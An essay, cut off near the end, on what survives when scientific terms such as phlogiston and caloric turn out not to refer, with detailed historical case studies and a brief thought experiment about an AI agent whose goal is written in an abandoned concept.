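# What survives when a scientific concept loses its referent, and whether an AI's goal could survive the same way

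## What does it mean for a scientific concept to lose its referent?

The referent of a word is the thing in the world that the word picks out. "The Moon" has a referent, but "phlogiston" has none. Eighteenth-century chemists used the word for a substance they thought escaped from things as they burned, and no such substance exists. Philosophers say that such a word fails to refer. When scientists discover that one of their central words fails to refer, the concept behind it has lost its referent, though only loosely speaking, because the referent never existed. After Antoine Lavoisier explained burning by oxygen in the 1780s, chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, but they still had a large stock of explanations and predictions that had relied on it, many of them good.

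"Phlogiston" and "electron" are theoretical terms, words that a theory introduces for things nobody observes directly, to account for what people do observe. Schurz explains in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence* that such terms are useful because they explain and unify the observable facts. The kinds of things that exist if a theory is true make up the theory's ontology. The philosopher Mary Hesse, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, treated an ontology as an answer to what the world is really made of, and thought that nothing in science changes more radically. Theories in Lavoisier's time included phlogiston, which was thought to leave a burning body; caloric, a fluid whose flow was thought to be heat; and oxygen, the gas with which a burning body combines. Modern chemists have kept only oxygen.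 Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but continued to explain heat by caloric.

Scientists can be wrong about a thing and still refer to it. Laudan (1981) reports in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that the philosopher Hilary Putnam counted a term as referring if something in the world roughly fits the theory's description of it. By this standard, John Dalton's "atom" and Niels Bohr's "electron" refer, although both men held many false beliefs about atoms and electrons. "Phlogiston" does not refer even by this lenient standard, and Putnam said the same of "ether", the name for the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled.

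### Three fates of a term

When a theory changes, scientists may do one of three things with a term. They may drop it, as they dropped "phlogiston" and "caloric". They may keep it but change their account of what it names, as they have repeatedly with "element". Or they may replace it with several terms that each take over part of its role. Schurz gives an example from phlogiston theory. "Rich in phlogiston" corresponds to a property in modern chemistry, the readiness to give up electrons, and "losing phlogiston" corresponds to a process, the giving up of electrons to a bonding partner, but "phlogiston" on its own has no such match. An expression in the new theory that plays the role of an old one is the old one's counterpart.

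As that case shows, the fates overlap, since chemists dropped the word and divided some of its explanatory role among other concepts. A word's survival is also poor evidence that its old meaning survived. Physicists kept the word "atom" and dropped "ether". Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), using an example from the philosopher Howard Stein, points out that the ether has much more in common with the modern electromagnetic field than today's atoms have with the indivisible particles of antiquity.

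### What success is supposed to prove

Philosophers care about these fates because of a dispute over scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is good evidence that the theory is roughly true, including the parts about things nobody can see. The realists' main argument borrows an everyday form of reasoning. Lyons (2025), in *Scientific Realism*, repeats an illustration from Bas van Fraassen, himself an opponent of realism: someone hears scratching in the wall and little feet at midnight, notices that cheese has gone, and infers a mouse. Realists reason in the same way from the success of science. Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and the name "no-miracles argument" stuck. In steps:

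1. Scientists use their theories to make accurate predictions and to intervene in nature, and the theories work.
2. If the theories were not approximately true, with central terms that refer, this success would be a miracle.
3. We should not accept a miracle where an ordinary explanation is available.
4. So the theories are probably approximately true, and their central terms probably refer.

Van Fraassen attacked premise 2 by arguing that current theories are successful because scientists discard the ones that fail. This explains why the surviving theories are good as a group, but the philosopher Alan Musgrave objected in 1985 that it doesn't explain why a particular theory, once chosen, should correctly predict something its inventors had never observed. Since then, realists have mostly rested their case on such novel predictions.

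The opposing argument is older than its name. In Paris in the 1890s public intellectuals were announcing the "bankruptcy of science", and Leo Tolstoy argued in 1893 that some of his century's science would look to later generations as scholasticism looked to his own. Henri Poincaré, answering the sceptics in 1900, granted that the public saw "ruins accumulated on ruins" and replied that ruins can still be good for something. Putnam, too, saw the danger to his own position, and in 1978 described a "disastrous" induction from the failure of past terms to the failure of present ones. Philosophers now call it the pessimistic induction:

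1. Many past theories were successful, yet scientists later rejected them, and by the lights of present science their central terms do not refer.
2. Our best present theories do not differ in kind from those.
3. So scientists will probably replace our theories as well, with successors on which the central terms of today's science do not refer.

### Laudan's 1981 paper

Most philosophers cite Larry Laudan's work for this argument. His opponents, including Putnam, held that reference explains a theory's success and that success is evidence of reference. Laudan tried to show that a theory can succeed even if its terms don't refer to anything real, and can fail even if they do.

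Theories whose terms refer to real things have often been unsuccessful. The chemical atomic theory of the eighteenth century was so disappointing that most chemists gave it up. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did poorly for some thirty years before geologists made major repairs to it and adopted it as orthodoxy. Atoms exist and continents move, but a theory can refer to real things and still be wrong about nearly everything they do.

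Laudan's best examples in the other direction are the ether theories of the 1830s and 1840s. Physicists used an optical ether to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version also made the surprising prediction that a bright spot would appear at the centre of a round disc's shadow, which experiment confirmed. James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Atomism was much less successful in the same decades.

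Laudan then listed twelve theories that, he claimed, were once successful and well confirmed but had central terms that do not refer. Seven come from physics and chemistry: phlogiston, caloric, the vibratory theory of heat, the effluvia proposed to explain static electricity, circular inertia, and the optical and electromagnetic ethers. The others are the crystalline spheres of the old astronomy, the four humours in medicine, vital forces in physiology, spontaneous generation, and a geology built around Noah's flood. Laudan suggested that for every successful past theory that does refer, one could find half a dozen that do not, but he offered no count to support that ratio. The list is also uneven. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theory change fairly questions whether the evidence for humours or crystalline spheres was as good as the evidence for present theories in the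 same fields.

A realist might claim only that a theory's success shows that *some* of its terms refer. Laudan objected that this weaker claim takes away realists' reason for requiring every new theory to preserve the referents of the old one, since an unspecified share of the old terms may refer to nothing.

What kind of argument is this? James Ladyman, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on structural realism, separates two readings. One is the pessimistic induction, which needs many cases. The other needs only one or two strong ones, because it works by counterexample:

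1. A theory is approximately true only if its central terms refer.
2. Some mature theories yielded successful novel predictions although their central terms do not refer.
3. So some theories with novel success are not approximately true.
4. So approximate truth is not necessary for novel success, and the success of other theories gives us no need to suppose that they are true.

It is hard to tell whether Laudan meant his 1981 argument as an induction. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, notes that Laudan never calls it one in the paper or uses the word "pessimistic". Yet Lyons observes, in an earlier survey also titled *Scientific Realism*, that Laudan embraced the standard induction in texts of 1977 and 1983.

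The induction is the weaker of the two. Laudan picked his cases because they were failures, and all of them predate the twentieth century. Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a larger collection and found that scientists had abandoned 15% of them. That figure somewhat understates how often theories fail, since recent ones have had little time to do so. Ludwig Fahrbach estimated that the usual examples come from the first 5% of all scientific work ever done, because the volume of research has doubled every fifteen to twenty years. Brad Wray replied that a scientist in 1950, or in 1890, could have wrongly dismissed past failures on the same grounds.

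Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001 that success can be an excellent sign of truth even when most successful theories are false. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and that every true theory succeeds along with 5% of the false ones. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed, so about seven in ten successful theories are false. Yet success raises a theory's chance of being true from 2% to about 29%. A long list of successful but false theories may therefore reflect only how rare true theories used to be.

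None of this affects the counterexample argument, which doesn't rely on a sample. Its critics object that it proves too little, because realists claim that success is a reliable sign of truth, and reliable signs have exceptions. Mizrahi compares this to flight, which is characteristic of birds even though kiwis can't fly. Lyons answers that each exception is a success that realists say would be inexplicable if the theory weren't true, so a longer list of exceptions gives realists more "miracles" to explain.

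The argument then depends on whether its cases are good ones. Musgrave objected that few of Laudan's theories, and arguably none, had any novel predictive success. "Arguably none" was too strong, because Laudan's paper includes Fresnel's bright spot. Lyons has since collected many more false theories with novel successes, including phlogiston and caloric. But premise 2 also requires that the theories' central terms fail to refer, and even that is open to dispute for phlogiston. Ladyman (2009) argues in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism* that we can regard some of the theory's central terms as referring. Examining two cases in detail will settle more here than listing a dozen others.

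### A goal written in abandoned terms

The same problem can arise for a machine. Theorists often describe an artificial agent, meaning a system that acts toward a goal, as having a world model and a utility function. The world model is the agent's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict the effects of its actions. The utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Those outcomes have to be described in some vocabulary, and the world model is the natural place to find one.

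Laudan pointed out that physicists can recover some laws of classical mechanics from relativity, as the results it gives at low speeds, but cannot recover the old claims about the density of the ether, because a theory cannot give a value to a variable that its language lacks. An AI's goal can run into the same problem. Suppose that engineers with the chemistry of 1770 build an agent to maximise the amount of phlogiston in a warehouse. The agent experiments, arrives at oxygen chemistry, and predicts fire and rust better than before, using a world model with no phlogiston in it. Its utility function has lost its input, which AI researchers call an ontological crisis. A chemist can drop the word and carry on, because the chemist wanted the predictions, but the agent's goal was to maximise phlogiston itself. It might fill the warehouse with charcoal or metals, since the old chemists held that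 both contained phlogiston, or it might rate every outcome as equally worthless. Can such a goal be carried over into the better model, and if several counterparts are available, who or what decides which one replaces phlogiston?

The history of science offers a fair test of any answer, because we know how the cases ended. We know the old theory, its replacement, and the old theory's domain of success, which is the range of circumstances in which its predictions held. We can also see what scientists did with each term. If a rule for carrying goals from one theory to the next gives absurd results for phlogiston or caloric, it is unlikely to do better on a case nobody has seen.

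Such a rule can seem more reliable in hindsight than it is, however. The philosopher Kyle Stanford warned that when we use present science to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it succeed, the two lists are bound to match. We can avoid this by identifying the old theory's successes without relying on its successor, as scientists have done. Einstein accepted that Newton's theory accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit. He could attribute that success to Newton's law of attraction without relying on his own theory, and he required his theory to recover the law as a limiting case. Similarly, before an agent settles on a new world model, it could record where its old one predicted well.

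## What did phlogiston theory get right?

Phlogiston chemists correctly saw that burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of process. They also knew how to reverse it, but their explanation of the accompanying changes in weight was wrong.

### The theory in five steps

In the seventeenth century the German chemist Johann Becher taught that bodies contain water and three kinds of earth, one of which makes them inflammable. Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) took over the scheme and named the inflammable earth phlogiston, from the Greek for "combustible". He regarded it as a "principle", meaning an ingredient that gives its own properties to whatever it joins. With the additions of later chemists, above all Joseph Priestley in England, the theory ran as follows:

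1. Anything that burns contains phlogiston. The phlogiston escapes with flame and heat, and ash remains.
2. A metal consists of phlogiston and a calx, the powder that a metal turns into when a chemist heats it strongly in air. (Chemists now call it an oxide.) Heating drives out the phlogiston and leaves the calx. Rusting is the same process at a slower pace.
3. Charcoal burns almost completely away, so it must be nearly pure phlogiston. When a smelter heats a calx with charcoal, phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx and restores the metal.
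4. Burning needs air because the phlogiston needs somewhere to go. A given amount of air can hold only so much, so a candle in a closed jar goes out once the air is saturated.
5. Animals load the air with phlogiston as they breathe, and plants take it out again, which is why the atmosphere stays fit to breathe.

Stahl had experiments to support the idea that something passes from one body to another. When he threw a little oil, pitch or tallow onto the ash that forms on molten tin, the ash turned back into tin. When he combined charcoal with vitriolic acid (now sulphuric acid), which doesn't burn, he got sulphur, which does. It was reasonable to conclude that an inflammable ingredient had passed out of the charcoal. On the modern account, something did pass between the substances in both experiments, but it was oxygen, which moved out of the ash and the acid rather than into them.

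Priestley tested the fifth step in August 1771, when he put a sprig of mint into air in which a candle had gone out. Ten days later, another candle burned in it perfectly well. He also used the theory to classify gases, then called airs. Air in which nothing more would burn was "phlogisticated". In 1774 he heated the red calx of mercury with a burning lens and collected a new gas. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, reports that it scored four to five times better than common air on Priestley's test of air quality. Priestley inferred that the gas could take up so much phlogiston because it initially held so little, and called it "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier renamed it oxygen, and philosophers still dispute whether Priestley's phrase referred to it.

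### The two accounts side by side

The table below gives four reactions, first as a chemist of the 1780s might have described them, then in modern notation. The pairs are adapted from *Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis, 2014), with specific metals filled in. "Inflammable air" is hydrogen, which several leading chemists took to be phlogiston.

| Reaction | Phlogiston theory | Modern equation |
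|---|---|---|
| Heating a metal in air | mercury (calx + phlogiston) → calx, with phlogiston going into the air | 2Hg + O₂ → 2HgO |
| Dissolving a metal in acid | zinc (calx + phlogiston) + acid → salt (calx + acid) + phlogiston as inflammable air | Zn + 2HCl → ZnCl₂ + H₂ |
| Heating a calx with charcoal | lead calx + charcoal (ash + phlogiston) → lead + ash | 2PbO + C → 2Pb + CO₂ |
| Heating a calx in inflammable air | lead calx + phlogiston → lead | PbO + H₂ → Pb + H₂O |

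A chemist who watched the reactions without weighing anything or collecting every product would find each line of the middle column correct. Both camps agreed on which starting materials give which results. Schurz and Votsis add that both also assumed every reaction has an inverse. The two camps disagreed over which substances are simple. Stahl thought the calx was simple and the metal a compound, while Lavoisier thought the reverse.

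### What would phlogiston have to weigh?

Suppose a chemist heats 216.6 g of red mercury calx until all of it has turned to metal. The yield is 200.6 g of mercury and 16.0 g of gas. If a metal is its calx plus phlogiston, then

weight of phlogiston = weight of metal − weight of calx = 200.6 g − 216.6 g = −16.0 g.

The answer is minus the weight of the gas. For any metal, the same subtraction gives minus the weight of the oxygen in the calx, because what is called gaining phlogiston in the theory is actually losing oxygen.

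Mercury calx was awkward for the theory in another way, because it turns into metal when heated without charcoal. Priestley heated it in a vessel filled with liquid mercury, without any air, so it is hard to say where the phlogiston needed to form the metal could have come from.

Chemists had known since at least the 1630s that some metals gain weight when they turn to calx, and Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed in 1772 that metals in general do. Phlogiston theorists explained this in several ways. Stahl once suggested that a calx is heavier because it is denser, although Robert Boyle had already found that calces are less dense than metals. In 1764 Chardenon proposed that phlogiston is naturally light and lifts whatever contains it. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would oppose him. Guyton proposed that phlogiston is lighter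 than air and buoys the metal up, as a cork buoys up a weight in water. But air weighs only about 1.2 g a litre, so to reduce the metal's weight by 16 g the phlogiston would have to displace about 13 litres of air, and the mercury in the example takes up only about 15 millilitres.

Metals gain weight when heated in air, although phlogiston theory says they lose phlogiston. The philosopher Hasok Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that few phlogiston theorists explained this by giving phlogiston negative weight, an answer often ridiculed in textbooks. Most accepted Lavoisier's finding that a metal absorbs something from the air, and held that phlogiston leaves at the same time, so the absorbed substance accounts for the extra weight. This reply is sensible, but they then had to say what that substance was.

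The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan said that a calx (a metal's oxide) contained fixed air (carbon dioxide), formed when the metal's phlogiston met dephlogisticated air (oxygen). He also held that phlogiston was inflammable air (hydrogen), but in 1781 Henry Cavendish had exploded inflammable air with dephlogisticated air and obtained water. Kirwan answered that the two gases form water at high temperatures and fixed air at low ones. Chemists then found no fixed air in calces at any temperature unless they contained carbon as an impurity. Kirwan gave up phlogiston in 1791, saying he knew of no clear and decisive experiment in which phlogiston and dephlogisticated air formed fixed air.

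Cavendish's own theory of 1784 was much better. He proposed that inflammable air is water with added phlogiston and that dephlogisticated air is water with its phlogiston removed. When the two combine, the phlogiston passes from one to the other and only water is left. When a metal turns to calx, it gives its phlogiston to dephlogisticated air, which becomes water and stays in the calx. If phlogiston weighs almost nothing, the weights add up correctly, since 200.6 g of mercury takes in 16.0 g of dephlogisticated air and the calx weighs 216.6 g. Cavendish saw that in his theory, adding dephlogisticated air is equivalent to removing phlogiston and adding water. He thought it would be very hard to decide between his theory and Lavoisier's by experiment, and he stayed with phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well.

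Chang considers this mature theory free of contradictions. That holds for metals and water, but Cavendish's treatment of acids fits badly with it. In his account, gaining phlogiston meant losing dephlogisticated air and gaining water for a metal, but only losing dephlogisticated air for the fumes of nitric acid, and one substance cannot do both. Blumenthal and Ladyman, in *Theory comparison and choice in chemistry, 1766-1791*, conclude that each of the main late phlogiston theories either reached its own impasse or contained something that other phlogiston theorists refused to accept.

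### Predictions that came true

Phlogiston theory made at least one successful novel prediction. If inflammable air is phlogiston, then a calx heated in it should absorb the gas and turn to metal, even without charcoal. In 1783 Priestley reported doing this with minium, a red calx of lead. He put it in a glass vessel of inflammable air standing over water and heated it with a large burning lens. Metallic lead formed, almost all the gas disappeared, and the water rose to take its place. Priestley wrote that he could not doubt that the calx was "imbibing something from the air".

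Lavoisier reversed the interpretation. He argued that the calx must have lost weight, as calces always do when they turn to metal, because its oxygen had combined with the inflammable air to make water. Nobody had noticed the water because the experiment was done over a trough of water. If Priestley had used 216.6 g of mercury calx, it would have consumed 2.0 g of inflammable air. A metal formed by absorbing the gas should weigh 218.6 g, but the real metal would have weighed 200.6 g, and there would have been 18.0 g of water. Priestley later repeated the experiment over mercury instead and found the water.

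Priestley had correctly predicted from his theory that inflammable air (hydrogen) would turn a calx into metal, but he was wrong about where the gas went. Lavoisier was also wrong at first. Chang notes that he had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, had tried to collect one in 1777 and again in 1781–82, and accepted that water is a compound only after hearing of Cavendish's result. That idea completed his system, and according to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution*, only then did he begin to attack phlogiston theory openly. In 1785 he told the Paris Academy that Stahl's phlogiston was imaginary.

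The Swedish pharmacist Carl Wilhelm Scheele used phlogiston theory to find new acids. Phlogiston chemists thought that sulphur was vitriolic acid plus phlogiston. By analogy, other substances might also contain an acid combined with phlogiston, and removing the phlogiston should isolate the acid. Scheele believed that nitric acid removes phlogiston, so he treated white arsenic with it and in 1775 announced a new acid, arsenic acid. Molybdic acid followed in 1778. Both acids are real, and the modern explanation is close to his, except that nitric acid takes electrons from the arsenic instead of phlogiston.

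In 1774 Scheele had also treated muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid, HCl) with a black mineral he called manganese and obtained a choking yellow-green gas, which he named "dephlogisticated muriatic acid". Chemists now call it chlorine, and if phlogiston is hydrogen, Scheele's name describes it exactly, as the acid with its hydrogen removed. Lavoisier's school renamed it "oxygenated muriatic acid" and expected to find oxygen in it, but it contains none. Scheele also noticed that the mineral dissolved only partly in acid alone but completely if he added sugar, and that honey and gum arabic helped too. He could explain what these substances had in common by saying they were all rich in phlogiston. A modern chemist would say they all give up electrons readily. Chang complains, with some justice, that Lavoisier's followers ignored observations like these.

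Scheele's general theory was nonetheless poor. He burned hydrogen in air over water, failed to notice the water it produced, and concluded that the product was heat, which had escaped through the pores of the glass. His work on acids depended instead on knowing which substances give up phlogiston and which take it, and this knowledge is the part of the theory that lasted.

### From phlogiston to electrons

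Lavoisier kept Stahl's classification and changed the bookkeeping. Burning, rusting and breathing still belonged together and still had an inverse, but wherever Stahl had phlogiston leaving, Lavoisier had oxygen arriving. Chemists called the process oxidation and its inverse reduction. (The second word came from metalworkers, who "reduced" a calx to metal.)

For a long time oxidation meant combining with oxygen. After physicists identified the electron in 1897, chemists came to define it more broadly. A substance is oxidised when it loses electrons and reduced when it gains them, and one cannot happen without the other. In the simplest bookkeeping, the mercury of the example turns to calx in two half-reactions:

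- Hg → Hg²⁺ + 2e⁻ (mercury loses two electrons and is oxidised)
- O + 2e⁻ → O²⁻ (oxygen gains them and is reduced)

This definition doesn't require oxygen. When sodium burns in chlorine, each sodium atom gives one electron to a chlorine atom, forming common salt. When zinc dissolves in acid, each zinc atom gives two electrons to a pair of hydrogen ions, which form hydrogen gas. Both reactions are oxidations, and a phlogiston chemist would have classed both with burning and rusting, as the table does for zinc. Lavoisier thought oxygen had to be involved when a metal dissolves in an acid, because he believed oxygen is what makes acids acidic. The discovery that things burn in chlorine also embarrassed his followers. Modern chemists therefore group reactions in a way that is in some respects closer to Stahl's than to Lavoisier's.

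Respiration and photosynthesis fit the same pattern. An animal passes electrons from its food to oxygen. A plant uses sunlight to pass electrons from water to carbon dioxide, and this releases oxygen, so Priestley's mint was reversing what the candle had done to the air.

Phlogiston cannot simply be equated with electrons. Electrons pass to a particular partner and stay with it, whereas phlogiston was supposed to escape as a flame and saturate the air. Electrons are also present in every substance, including ash, calx and water, which Stahl's followers regarded as poor in phlogiston or free of it. Substances differ in how readily they give electrons up, which is why Schurz found no counterpart for phlogiston on its own. The electrons that move when 200.6 g of mercury turns to calx weigh about a thousandth of a gram. No balance of the period could have detected that, and a positive weight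 cannot explain the minus 16 grams that phlogiston would have had to weigh.

In *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, Doppelt (2012) holds that the truth of the modern theory of oxidation and reduction best explains why phlogiston theory worked. This seems right, but a chemist in 1790 could not have used this explanation to decide which parts of phlogiston theory to keep, because it relies on a theory developed more than a century later.

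### The lost explanation of metals

Chemists also lost an explanation when they abandoned phlogiston. Gold, iron, tin and copper are all shiny and can be hammered into shape, while their calces are dull powders that differ from one another. Phlogiston theorists explained the likeness between metals by saying that they all contain phlogiston, which makes them metallic. Lavoisier treated each metal as a simple substance, which left the likeness unexplained.

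The properties that metals share went unexplained for about a century. In 1900 the physicist Paul Drude proposed that a metal contains electrons that move freely among its atoms, which explained why metals conduct electricity and heat so well. Quantum mechanics improved the account in the late 1920s, and physicists now trace metals' shine and malleability to the same shared electrons. So metals do have a common ingredient, in a sense, and it is connected with their readiness to give up electrons and turn to calx. In 1770 Priestley had even suggested that charcoal conducts electricity because of the phlogiston in it.

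The explanation of metallic properties that chemists lost was not very good. Sulphur and charcoal were also supposed to be rich in phlogiston, but neither is malleable, and phlogiston theorists could not explain why phlogiston makes one body metallic and another merely inflammable. Conduction was also a problem, because Priestley knew that water conducts, and the textbook he relied on said that water has no affinity for phlogiston. Chemists mainly lost a good question, about what makes a body metallic, which Lavoisier's chemists had no means of answering and largely stopped asking.

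### Did chemists abandon phlogiston too soon?

In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, and at greater length in his 2012 book *Is Water H₂O?*, Chang argues that neither phlogiston theory nor Lavoisier's theory was clearly better on the evidence of the time. Lavoisier's theory had serious failures too. He was wrong about acids, and he held that the heat of a fire comes out of oxygen gas as it condenses, although gunpowder burns without oxygen gas. Chang also disputes the usual story of a swift and nearly unanimous conversion. He lists 24 dissenters, including die-hards such as Priestley, fence-sitters such as Cavendish, and younger critics such as Humphry Davy, who showed that chlorine is an element and for a while considered reviving phlogiston. As late as 1800, Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, wrote that the French system "already totters on its base".

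His boldest suggestion is that science might have reached chemical energy and the electron sooner if some chemists had gone on working with phlogiston. William Odling had already argued in 1871 that phlogiston theorists were groping towards the idea of energy, and the chemist Gilbert Newton Lewis said something similar about electricity in 1926.

Kusch replies that the list of dissenters is misleading. Three of them had died by 1786, before Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789. According to one count of French authors, 45 had accepted the core of the new chemistry by 1789, another 24 did so in the 1790s, and six held out. He also argues that there was no single phlogiston system to preserve. Stahl, Kirwan and Cavendish used the word for different things, and most of the speculation that linked phlogiston to electricity conflicted with what the leading British chemists believed. The foremost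 expert on that link, the Dutchman Martinus van Marum, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better.

Kusch also argues that so many chemists changed their minds because they had good grounds for trusting one side's experiments over the other's. The best example is a dispute over mercury calx. In 1790 and 1791 several German phlogiston theorists claimed that freshly made calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier had used old material that had absorbed water. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt of Berlin repeated the experiment many times before more than a dozen witnesses, partly with calx that his opponents had sent him. Each time he got oxygen, equal in weight to what the calx had lost. German resistance weakened within months.

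Klein (2014), in *A Revolution that never happened*, suggests another reason the change was easy. Both camps already treated most laboratory substances as stable building blocks that chemists could combine and separate again, and both did careful quantitative experiments, so a chemist could switch theories without relearning the subject.

Chang argues persuasively that the evidence against phlogiston was weaker than textbooks suggest. The claim that chemists lost decades by dropping it is much less convincing, because it assumes that the word's meaning would have developed in the right direction. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, argues that it probably would not have, because several prominent phlogiston theorists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen, and this identification was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth century. He concludes that chemists could rationally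 have kept or dropped phlogiston, but that keeping it would have been unlikely to bring the benefits Chang expects.

The agent whose goal was to fill a warehouse with phlogiston would have started collecting hydrogen if it had updated its world model in 1800 by following the chemists who still used the word. If it had waited until the electron was discovered, it would have found that its old concept best matched the transfer of electrons, which it could not store.

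## What became of caloric?

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but kept caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. His 1789 textbook listed it among the simple substances, along with light, oxygen and hydrogen, and physicists and chemists went on using it until about 1850. They developed far more measurements and mathematics for caloric than anyone had for phlogiston, so we can trace each of its roles separately. Most of those roles passed to quantities that physicists still use, but no single quantity took on all of them.

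### A fluid that repels itself

Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, describe Lavoisier's version of the theory. In this version, caloric is a fluid of weightless particles that repel one another but are attracted to the particles of ordinary matter. It flows from warmer bodies to colder ones, and no process creates or destroys it.

These few assumptions explained a good deal. A heated body expands because the extra caloric pushes its particles apart, and a gas presses on its container for the same reason. Substances differ in heat capacity because some take in more caloric than others for the same rise in temperature. In the second part of his attack on phlogiston, translated as *Lavoisier’s “Reflections on phlogiston” II* (2015), Lavoisier traced changes of volume, heat capacity and the heat of melting to this subtle fluid, which penetrates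 porous bodies.

Caloric theorists also distinguished two states of the fluid. Sensible caloric affects a thermometer, while latent caloric has combined with matter and does not. The distinction came from the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, who in the early 1760s hung two similar glass globes in a large hall at 47 °F. One held water at 33 °F and the other an equal weight of ice that was just beginning to melt. The water warmed by 7 °F, to 40 °F, in half an hour. The ice took ten and a half hours, 21 times as long, to melt and reach the same temperature. If heat entered both globes at the same rate, the ice had taken in enough to warm water by 21 × 7 = 147 °F, but its temperature had risen by only 8 °F. The remaining 139 degrees' worth of heat had melted it. That is about 77 degrees on the Celsius scale, compared with a modern figure of about 80.

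Because caloric could not vanish, the missing heat had to be somewhere in the water, and Black realised that freezing releases it again. His account of the mechanism was much weaker. As Votsis and Schurz point out, he supposed, without independent evidence, that caloric combines with the particles of water in such a way that thermometers cannot detect it.

### The speed of sound

Isaac Newton had worked out how fast sound should travel from the density of air and its resistance to squeezing. In modern notation,

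speed = √(k × pressure ÷ density),

where k is the percentage by which the pressure rises when the volume shrinks by 1%. Newton assumed that the air stays at the same temperature, which makes k equal to 1. For air at 0 °C his formula gives 280 metres a second, but the measured speed is 331.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected the error by recognising that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape, so the air warms up and pushes back harder. Caloric theorists could already explain the warming by saying that compression forces latent caloric out into the sensible state. With k at its true value of about 1.40, the calculated speed is 331 metres a second, which agrees with the measurement.

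The agreement would prove little if k had been calculated from the speed of sound, as it was at first. In *The Caloric Theory of Heat and Carnot's Principle*, the physicist Hugh Callendar (1911) recounts how others then measured it independently. Laplace announced in 1816 that k must equal the ratio of air's two specific heats, which is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. Clément and Désormes obtained 1.354 in 1819 from pressure changes in compressed air, and Gay-Lussac and Welter obtained 1.375 in 1822. Those values give speeds of 326 and 328 metres a second, within 2% of the correct speed.

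Callendar adds that Laplace's theorem about the ratio follows from the definitions of the quantities, whatever heat is. At the time, however, it seemed the strongest support yet for caloric, because those who thought heat was motion had no explanation.

Another apparent success of caloric theory rested on a faulty measurement. Laplace calculated that the specific heat of air, per gram, should fall by about 8% as the pressure rises from 740 to 1,000 millimetres of mercury. Delaroche and Bérard had already measured it at those two pressures and found 0.267 and 0.245, also a fall of 8%. Henri-Victor Regnault's experiments, published in the 1850s, showed that both the calculation and the measurement were wrong, and that pressure makes hardly any difference. No later theory had to preserve this "success", although anyone listing caloric's achievements in 1825 would have included it.

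### Carnot's waterfall

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work an engine can get out of heat, and whether another substance would do better than steam. He compared the engine to a waterfall. The work falling water can do depends on the quantity of water and the height of the drop. He thought that, similarly, the work heat can do depends on the quantity of caloric and the difference in temperature between the boiler and the condenser. In his view, the caloric passes through the engine as water passes over a wheel.

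Carnot's best engine is a reversible one. It has no friction and never lets heat pass directly between bodies at noticeably different temperatures, so it can also run backwards, using work to move heat from the condenser to the boiler. His theorem is that no engine can do better. Callendar gives the proof in a tidied form:

1. Suppose that some engine gets more work from a given quantity of heat than a reversible engine working between the same two temperatures.
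2. Use part of that work to run the reversible engine backwards, so that it returns to the boiler all the heat that the first engine took.
3. The boiler is now as it was, but some work is left over.
4. By repeating the process, we could have unlimited work without burning any fuel, which is impossible.
5. So no engine beats a reversible one, and all reversible engines between the same two temperatures do equally well, whatever substance they use.

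Carnot tested the conclusion with the data he had. He calculated the work that a unit of heat would yield for each degree of fall in temperature at 78.7 °C, the boiling point of alcohol. He got 1.230 kilogram-metres per kilocalorie for alcohol vapour and 1.212 for steam. The two results differ by about 1.5%, although the substances are quite unlike each other. Carnot's theorem is still part of physics.

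### Rumford, Joule and Clausius

Friction was a difficulty for the theory from the start, because two bodies rubbed together grow hot even though nothing hotter has touched them. Caloric theorists replied that rubbing releases latent caloric by grinding the material into filings, which hold less of it than the solid did.

Count Rumford tested this reply in Munich, where he supervised the boring of cannon. In an experiment published in 1798, he pressed a blunt borer against the metal and brought 26.5 pounds of cold water to the boil in two and a half hours. The borer produced only 4,145 grains of metal powder, about 270 grams. If the heat had come out of the powder, each gram must have released enough to boil about 45 grams of cold water. Yet Rumford found that the powder had the same specific heat as the solid metal. The supply of heat also seemed inexhaustible, whereas a body should eventually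 run out of heat if heat is a substance.

Callendar thinks this should have satisfied any reasonable philosopher, although it wasn't quite conclusive. Rumford had measured how much heat the powder needed for each degree, not how much it contained in total. His own view, that heat is a kind of motion, couldn't yet replace the fluid theory either, because nobody knew how to measure the motion or whether a given amount of it always produced the same amount of heat.

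In the 1840s, James Joule found that it takes about 1,400 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by 1 °C. He also concluded that when an engine does work, the heat it converts does not reach the condenser. This contradicted Carnot's picture of caloric falling through the engine undiminished. According to Saslow's *A History of Thermodynamics* (2020), William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, at first hesitated to accept Joule's conclusion because he saw no evidence that heat could turn completely into work with no other change.

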